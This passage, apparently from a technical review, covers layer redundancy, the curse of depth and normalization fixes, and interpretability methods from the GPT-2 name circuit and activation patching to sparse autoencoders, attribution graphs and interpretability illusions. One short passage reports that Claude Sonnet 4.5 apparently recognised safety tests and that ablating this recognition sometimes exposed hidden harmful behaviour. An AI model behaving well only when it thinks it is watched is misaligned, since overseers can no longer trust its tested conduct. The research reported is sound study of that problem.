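MMLU scores understated the harm of removing layers, though. The loss on ordinary web text rose steadily with each layer removed, even after healing. Removing any number of layers also hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Gromov and colleagues suggest that early layers store most of the knowledge while later ones matter more for reasoning.

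These models are now old, but newer work also finds that the effect of removing layers is hard to predict from scores for individual layers. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) explains that removing one layer changes the input to the layers after it, so the effects of several removals don't add up. Removing either one of two layers might be harmless only because the remaining one can perform the same function. The paper concludes that the calibration used to judge the layers matters more than the algorithm that searches for the best set to remove.

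### Do deeper language models compute more?

A deeper model could use its extra layers to build on earlier results or to spread the same work over more steps. Csordás, Manning and Potts (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025) investigated this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten GSM8K problems for most tests.

They found that the layers' relative contributions dropped sharply around the middle of the model and rose again only in the last few layers. They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the contributions of later layers. They recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, since a late layer might be needed only occasionally. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers' contributions much less than skipping one in the first half.

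However, the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the next token. Skipping them only at earlier tokens had very small effects on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. The second half of the model therefore seems to refine the current prediction without preparing results for later use.

If harder problems require longer chains of computation, they should rely more on late layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. If layer 1 had three times the effect of layer 2 and no other layer had any, the score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level of the MATH dataset, and 20 for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that require combining facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty or the number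 of steps.

To compare models of different depths, one study trained linear maps to predict each layer's residual stream in Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer's stream in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through both models. This suggests that the larger model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. But the maps' error, like CKA, depends mainly on the largest parts of the stream, so both measures could easily miss a new computation with a small output.

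*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes under-use their depth, including versions trained to reason at length, though it also calls for better-validated measures. Under-use doesn't seem inevitable, because when Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers.

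Extra layers may also help without computing anything new. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance across 132 open models, even after they controlled for other aspects of scale. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the part of the loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would halve it. According to the paper, this is probably because many similar layers reduce error by averaging, as repeated measurements do. If so, similar layers are an inefficient way to lower the loss, but removing them would still raise it.

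### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame weak late layers on the position of layer normalization. Most current language models use Pre-LN, which normalises the input to each component but not the residual stream itself:

new stream = old stream + f(LN(old stream))

Here f is an attention block or an MLP, and LN is layer normalization. For a simple derivation, treat each layer as a single f. Because f always receives an input of standard size, suppose its output always has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the stream. If the stream starts with a variance of 1, its variance before layer ℓ is ℓ, and

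relative contribution of layer ℓ = 1/√ℓ.

Layer 4 contributes 50% and layer 64 only 12.5%. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that a late layer needs an output about √ℓ times as large to overwrite what the stream already holds. Training can enlarge the layer's weights, but weight decay limits this growth.

The growth also affects gradients. Because of the residual connection, the layer's total slope is 1 plus the product of the slopes of f and LN. The slope of LN is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the stream's standard deviation. As σ grows, the total slope approaches 1, so the layer passes its input on almost unchanged.

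Sun and colleagues say the variance grows exponentially, but they prove only an exponential upper bound. In their formula, each layer multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation. This turns σ² into σ² + σ and raises σ by about one half, so the variance grows roughly with the square of the depth.

Their experiments support the link to normalization more directly. They removed single layers from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models and found that late layers usually mattered little for MMLU. In BERT-Large, which normalizes the residual stream after each addition (Post-LN), the early layers mattered less. Two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in the position of normalization showed the same contrast.

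LayerNorm Scaling limits the growth of variance with depth by multiplying the output of each normalization by 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the layer number. This halves the normalized input at layer 4 and reduces it to an eighth at layer 64. In a 130-million-parameter model, the last layer's variance reached 175 without scaling and about 25 with it.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) tested the method independently, with much longer training. The table compares both teams' results. The losses for the first two models are the natural logarithms of Sun and colleagues' perplexities.

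| Model | Team | Training tokens | Loss with Pre-LN | Loss with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 130M | Sun and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3.29 | 3.25 |
| LLaMA, 1B | Sun and colleagues | 8.9 billion | 2.83 | 2.75 |
| OLMo, 7B | Sun and colleagues | 20 billion | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| SmolLM, 360M | Kapl and colleagues | 200 billion | 2.18 | 2.16 |
| SmolLM, 1.7B | Kapl and colleagues | 400 billion | 1.96 | 1.97 |

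The gains in the first three rows are substantial, but the gain for the larger SmolLM model disappeared. With scaling, that model did better on synthetic reasoning tasks (44.4% instead of 34.8%) but worse on mathematical word problems (11.0% instead of 13.8%). The two teams used different architectures, data and amounts of training, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

Kapl and colleagues also found that scaling reduced the use of late layers. This follows from the simple derivation if each layer's output shrinks along with its input. The stream then grows more slowly, but the late layers' outputs shrink by a larger factor than the stream does, so layer 64's relative contribution falls from 12.5% to about 5%. LayerNorm Scaling may therefore lower the loss in some models for a different reason than the one Sun and colleagues give.

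### New residual connections in 2026

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) confirmed in controlled experiments that deeper Pre-LN models have a larger final variance and use their layers less effectively. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small language model that uses LayerNorm Scaling. Other designs change the residual connection.

Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, return to normalising the residual stream after each addition (Post-LN), which keeps its size under control. Post-LN had fallen out of favour because it makes large models unstable, which they attribute to gradients vanishing along the ordinary residual path. Their design, KEEL, replaces that path with a Highway-style connection that regulates how much of the old stream to carry forward. They report better results with KEEL than with Pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024 layers.

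*LayerRoPE* (2026) widens the residual stream instead of damping what layers add to it. In a comparison of models with up to 512 layers, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, and Pre-LN stopped improving after 256. LayerRoPE had the lowest loss at every depth, even when each method used its best learning rate. The LayerRoPE and KEEL teams ran these comparisons themselves. A lower loss also doesn't by itself show that late layers are doing more complex work.

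### When a layer that changes little is still needed

A change of scale that leaves the network's function the same can raise or lower CKA without making the layer any more or less important. Skipping the layer avoids this problem because comparing the network's outputs with and without it measures the layer's effect directly.

The result still depends on which answers the researcher checks. If a layer is essential for one prompt in 1,000, removing it lowers average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Gromov and colleagues' results on GSM8K show that accuracy can fall even on a common type of task while MMLU scores barely change. A better test compares the original and shortened models prompt by prompt, includes difficult and rare tasks, and reports the worst changes as well as the average. It should also remove all the chosen layers together, both with and without healing, because this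 further training can change the remaining layers so that they replace the removed layers' function. Even without retraining, later layers sometimes compensate for a missing one.

A removal test can't show whether the layer was needed during training. It may have helped other layers learn something they can now do without it. To test this, researchers can train the shallower network from scratch on the same data, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their image classifiers. If this network performs as well as the shortened one, the removed layers weren't needed for learning either. If it does worse, training the deeper network and then removing layers may be the better method.

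Kapl and colleagues' main experiment shows that a network may need its full depth for only part of training. They started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers, four at a time, until it reached the intended depth. This made training 29% faster than starting with all the layers. With the better of their two ways of choosing which layers to copy, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the same loss as the model trained at full depth (1.96) and scored 18.6% on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8%. Its late layers were also harder to remove, so how a network trains affects which of its layers are redundant.

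For a designer, the fairest comparison also lets the shallower network use the computation it saves, for example on wider layers or more training data. A layer can improve a network but still help less than using the same computation in one of these ways.

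## How do researchers use these tools to reverse-engineer a network?

Removing a layer can show that a network needs it, but not what the layer computes. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work that out.

Researchers use recordings of activations to form a hypothesis about a mechanism, and interventions to test it. They need the interventions because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. For example, a probe might detect the name "Mary" in dozens of places in a language model even if only a few of them affect the answer.

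In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used this approach to study how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their study is still the standard for tracing a circuit by hand.

### Scoring the answer

The right completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The team generated similar sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and scored the model with the logit difference:

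logit difference = logit of the right name − logit of the wrong name

Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was only 49% because other words can also come next.

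The logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that only detects that a name should come next. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure partly because it can also reveal components that make the right answer less likely.

### Splitting the score between components

Because the logits are a sum over components, so is the logit difference. Calculating each component's share is called logit attribution:

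contribution = component's output · (unembedding of "Mary" − unembedding of "John")

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose the stream is two numbers wide and the unembeddings are (2, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John". Their difference is (2, −1).

| Component | Output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Head B | (0, 1) | −1.0 |
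| MLP | (0.25, 0) | 0.5 |
| Sum | (1.75, 1.5) | 2.0 |

Summing the outputs gives "Mary" a logit of 3.5 and "John" a logit of 1.5, a difference of 2.0. In a real model, the final layer normalization rescales the stream first, so the calculation has to apply the same rescaling to every component.

To rank GPT-2's heads, Wang and colleagues measured direct effects with an intervention. They replaced what one head sends to the logits with what it sends for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and kept all the other heads' outputs fixed. Only a few heads had a large effect. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 favoured the right name, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the wrong one. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.)

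### Reading the attention patterns

At the last token, "to", the three helpful heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). The team also calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. In more than 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens whose logits the output raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these heads name movers because they copy whichever name they attend to.

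The two unhelpful heads have much the same attention pattern as the name movers, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Someone who looked only at the attention patterns could easily mistake these "negative name movers" for name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

The patterns also don't explain why the name movers choose "Mary" over "John". Some earlier component must influence them.

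### Patching activations between prompts

Activation patching can locate such components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend a pair of prompts that differ in one important respect. For example:

- Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The right answer to the corrupted prompt is "John", but the researcher keeps measuring the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

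1. Run the clean prompt, save its activations and record the logit difference.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value.
4. Calculate how much of the original difference this restores.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, uses the standard score for the last step:

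patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for the clean prompt, −1.0 for the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after patching. The score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three-quarters of the difference between the two prompts. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. A negative score means the patch moved the logit difference further from its clean value.

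Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component that reads from two others, A and B. If it needs both, restoring A alone doesn't bring the behaviour back because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either one is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it.

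The result also depends on the corrupted prompt, because patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the prompts. The pair above wouldn't reveal a head that detects that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both prompts. Wang and colleagues usually replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". This removes the repeated name but keeps the grammar.

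### Following the paths between heads

Ordinary patching lets a change spread through every later layer, so it can't show whether one head influences another directly. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test a single connection, for example from head A to the query of head B:

1. Run the model on the sentence with unrelated names and save A's output.
2. Run the original sentence with that output in place of A's own. Keep all the other heads' outputs at their original values, and save the query that B would now compute.
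3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only B's query to the saved one, and measure the drop in the logit difference.

The team averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of sentences and worked backwards from the logits. They found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 strongly influenced the name movers' queries. When they patched these four connections, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these four heads "S-inhibition heads" because they reduce attention to the subject of the sentence.

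The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John". They could be telling the name movers to avoid either the name "John" or the position where it first appeared. To separate these signals, the team replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals were different. The resulting logit differences roughly followed the formula

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

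where each signal is 1 if it is the original and −1 if it is reversed. The name signal is 0 if it comes from an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". Position was the more important signal.

Path patching traced the position signal to two kinds of earlier head. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the token after it, "went". Induction heads were already known for continuing repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they raise the score of B when A appears again. Here, their output instead helps mark where "John" first appeared.

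### The assembled circuit

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to "went" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
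| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | Replace the name movers if they are missing |

In short, the circuit detects which name appears twice, directs attention away from it and copies the other one.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup heads that had contributed little before now did most of the copying. They suggest that this backup behavior might come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

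### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. One test measured faithfulness, which is whether the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model. They ablated every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with its average over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. They used averages because setting outputs to zero gave noisy results. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

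The 26 heads account for how attention moves the names around, but not for the whole computation. The team left all the MLPs in place, and the model can't do the task if every MLP after the first is removed.

A circuit can also be faithful and still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to do the task. A circuit containing just one of them performs perfectly. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. A circuit is complete only if it and the model still behave similarly whichever of the circuit's heads we remove from both.

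There are too many combinations of heads to test them all. The circuit did well when the team removed random sets of heads or entire groups. However, it failed the hardest completeness test, which searched for the worst combinations. The search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's whole logit difference.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the team found a case where removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of 3.56, usually with the rest of its group already removed. This threshold is low, and some heads barely meet it.

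A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but removing random heads or whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. In the search for the worst combinations of heads to remove, the two circuits did about equally badly.

If GPT-2 finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. The team tested this prediction by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John gives her something. The wrong name had the higher logit in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without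 knowing the circuit.

### Why heads and neurons are not enough

The circuit's labels describe what each head does in one kind of sentence, but the same heads do other things elsewhere. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that large components play many unrelated roles across texts.

Single neurons are smaller, but they are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in its activations. For example, two numbers can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first number then changes with all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. The overlap does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,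 Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise without it.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions, which researchers call features. To train one, a researcher runs the language model on a large collection of text and stores the activations from one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. The autoencoder then learns to rewrite each stored activation, h, in two steps:

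feature activations = ReLU(encoder weights × h + biases)

reconstruction = decoder weights × feature activations

Each column of the decoder weights is one feature's direction. There are usually several times as many features as there are numbers in h, but only a few should be active at once. The standard loss, averaged over the stored activations, is

loss = ‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ × sum of the feature activations

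The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. The language model's own weights don't change.

Suppose h is (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder could reconstruct h perfectly by combining feature A, with direction (1, 0) and activation 3, and feature B, with direction (0, 1) and activation 4. The loss would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If it also had a feature C with direction (0.6, 0.8), it could reconstruct h with C alone at an activation of 5, and the loss would be 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Training therefore favours the explanation with one feature.

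Every direction must have a length of 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could make the directions ten times as long and the activations a tenth as large, which would reduce the penalty without using fewer features.

The penalty also makes activations too small. In the example, lowering C from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Barez and colleagues describe several variants that avoid this shrinkage. A top-k autoencoder, for instance, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest feature activations.

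Training needs a lot of data because many concepts are rare. A feature that is active for one token in a million appears only about 1,000 times in a billion tokens. If each token's activation is 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, storing one activation for each of those billion tokens takes about 8 terabytes. Goodfire collected 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, which shows that collecting this much data is now practical even for a very large model.

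The trained features have no names, so researchers label each one, by hand or with a language model, based on the texts that activate it most strongly. They can also put the reconstructions back into the model being studied and measure how much its loss rises.

### Connecting features in an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in a network, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the computation of the MLPs. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features.

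Transcoders imitate MLPs imperfectly. When the largest transcoder replaced the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original model was at least 80% confident.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the imitation in two ways. They add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and they fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values from the original model. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

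effect = activation of the source feature × weight of the connection

In this invented example, the target is a feature that promotes the word "Austin":

| Source | Activation | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Error terms | – | – | −0.2 |
| Total input | | | 3.0 |

An attribution graph shows the active features, input tokens, error terms and output logits as nodes, and their effects on one another as arrows. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the least influential nodes and arrows. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles. The graph shows what information moves between tokens, but it doesn't explain why the attention heads moved it, because the method treats attention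 patterns as fixed. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads work by changing attention patterns, so this method would miss the most interesting step in their circuit.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph suggests that the model both works out the state and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. One path runs from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". Another runs more directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

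The team labelled and grouped the features, then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most convincing test, the team replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is strong evidence that the "Texas" step affects the answer, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento.

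Changes in the output matter more here than changes in other features. During each intervention, the team holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects on earlier features match the graph.

Predictions about interventions are not always accurate. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they strongly suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The interventions confirmed that the last digit has its own path but did not show exactly how that path works.

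Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

### Open tools for tracing circuits

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of circuit-tracer, the library introduced by Hanna and colleagues. Given an open model and a transcoder trained for it, the library calculates the attribution graph, displays it in a browser and lets users test it by setting features to new values. The public website Neuronpedia hosts the display, so users can explore graphs without installing anything. Neuronpedia also gives access to published sparse autoencoders, such as Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B, which saves researchers from training their own.

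*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted the library to versions of Gemma 3 that accept images. Calculating a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100 GPU.

Reading the graph can take longer than calculating it, because a person has to group the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave this job to a language model, which worked from descriptions of the features. The model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The researchers already knew what that step should be, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the method works on graphs where nobody knows what to expect. They also had the model annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, then used a second language model to choose the ones worth a person's time.

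*CircuitKIT* (2026) brings together 13 algorithms that automatically search for circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, like the one in GPT-2. It also includes six ways to test the result, and users can supply their own data for a new task.

### What researchers now do with large models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026, examines Claude Sonnet 4.5 without training a dictionary of features. It builds on the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate layer's residual stream by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens would score highest. The logit lens works badly in early layers, which represent information differently from the last layer.

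The new method, the Jacobian lens, first translates the stream into the form used by the last layer. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the residual stream affects the final stream at the same position and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J. The lens is then

token scores = softmax(unembedding × norm(J × h))

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and norm is the model's final normalization. The highest scores give a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

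When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In some safety tests it included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Ablating these representations sometimes exposed hidden harmful behaviour. Ablation is much better evidence than the words alone because it shows that the representations affected the model's behaviour.

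The lens's output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model, and in its basic form the lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. Because it gives a list of words rather than a circuit, it explains less about how the model reached its answer than an attribution graph does.

Only Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet 4.5, because the experiments require the models' weights. Outsiders can explore the published attribution graphs for Haiku, but they can't suppress a feature to check whether a graph is right. Comparing Sonnet-type models before and after the final stages of training also requires intermediate versions that companies rarely publish.

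The methods and the code for the GPT-2 study are public, so anyone can run the same interventions on that model. Neuronpedia has Jacobian lens results for open models, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on one. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares its automatic grouping with a public, hand-made version of the Dallas circuit and finds similar groups. For attribution graphs on an open model, the main obstacle is training the transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as a significant investment needed before the first graph can be made.

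## How can inspection mislead an interpretability researcher?

Researchers usually start an interpretability study by reading a network's activations. They then intervene on the network, often break its activations down into features, and finally explain the mechanism. Each step can produce an interpretability illusion, a result that looks like clear evidence of what the network does but comes from something else, such as the choice of texts or the method itself.

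### One neuron with three meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, an older language model from Google. They used 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes at a special summary token.

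Neuron 221's top-activating sentences followed a different pattern in each of three datasets. Those from Quora asked what songs meant, those from one of the Wikipedia sets described historical events and began with a date, and in those from the novels, characters took things out of pockets, coats or briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have thought the neuron easy to interpret and reached a confident but wrong conclusion.

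To see how common this was, the team had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without telling them whether it was a top ten or a random selection.

| How the team chose the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 80% |
| Highest score along a random direction | 82% |
| At random | 14% |

A sentence's score along a random direction is the sum of the 768 numbers that represent it, each multiplied by a random weight. Training gave these directions no purpose, but their highest-scoring sentences looked as coherent as the neurons' did. Across the four collections of sentences, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

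Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences form clusters. The sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and therefore similar. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction come from a different cluster in each collection.

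Some directions do have a stable meaning. The team sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but most trends were specific to certain collections.

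To avoid the illusion, the team recommends testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token. It argues that its findings may avoid the illusion because the top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a varied collection of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron were most active only in a certain kind of text.

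### How the experimental setup changes the result

Activation patching doesn't rely on top examples, but it needs a corrupted prompt, and the way researchers make that prompt can change which components seem important. Some add random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Others replace those words with similar ones, such as by changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares adding noise with replacing words on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, patching the MLPs gave a clear peak around layer 16, which suggests that the model recalls facts there. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with replaced words, which hardly stood out.

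Noise can push a network into states that never occur in normal use. In the names task from the previous section, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name in ordinary sentences. With noise on the repeated name, they attend almost equally to the two names (26% and 21%). Restoring the S-inhibition heads should bring back the right answer, because those heads steer the name movers. This restored the whole logit difference when the researchers had replaced the name, but only about half of it when they had added noise. They therefore recommend replacing words where possible. Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks, however, and replacement gave sharper ones in some arithmetic tasks.

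The choice of metric can make a researcher miss a component. Head 11.10 lowers the right name's logit, so restoring the head's original activation in a corrupted run should make the right name less likely. But in the run where the repeated name was replaced, the right name's probability was already only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The researchers counted an effect only if it was at least two standard deviations from the average, here a drop of at least 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so they would have missed it using probability alone. The logit difference has no such lower limit, and measuring it revealed the head.

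The results also depend on which words are changed. Changing only the repeated name failed to reveal most of the three name movers, while changing the two names at the start of the sentence revealed all of them with almost every method.

The measured effect of ablating a component depends on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a component outputs 9 for half of all prompts and 11 for the other half. On a prompt where it outputs 11, setting it to zero changes it by 11, while setting it to its average changes it by only 1. The large effect of setting it to zero mostly reflects the loss of a constant 10, which is the same for every prompt and so doesn't show how the network distinguishes them. But no prompt produces the average, 10, either. Using the component's output from another prompt avoids this problem, although the result then depends on which prompt the researcher picks.

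### Layers that make up for a missing one

Even a well-chosen ablation can underestimate a component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. They estimated each layer's importance in two ways. Logit attribution measured how much the layer added directly to the logit of the most likely token. Ablation measured how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output for other prompts.

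Ablating a layer should have a larger effect than the layer's direct contribution, since ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, its effect was smaller because later layers compensated. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLPs normally lower the top token's logit, but they lowered it less once the attention layer was gone. For layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

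If a layer adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit and later layers make up 70% of the loss when it is removed, the logit falls by only 0.6. A researcher who ranked layers by ablation alone could place this layer below one that adds 1.0 and has no backup.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss. Later studies of self-repair include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

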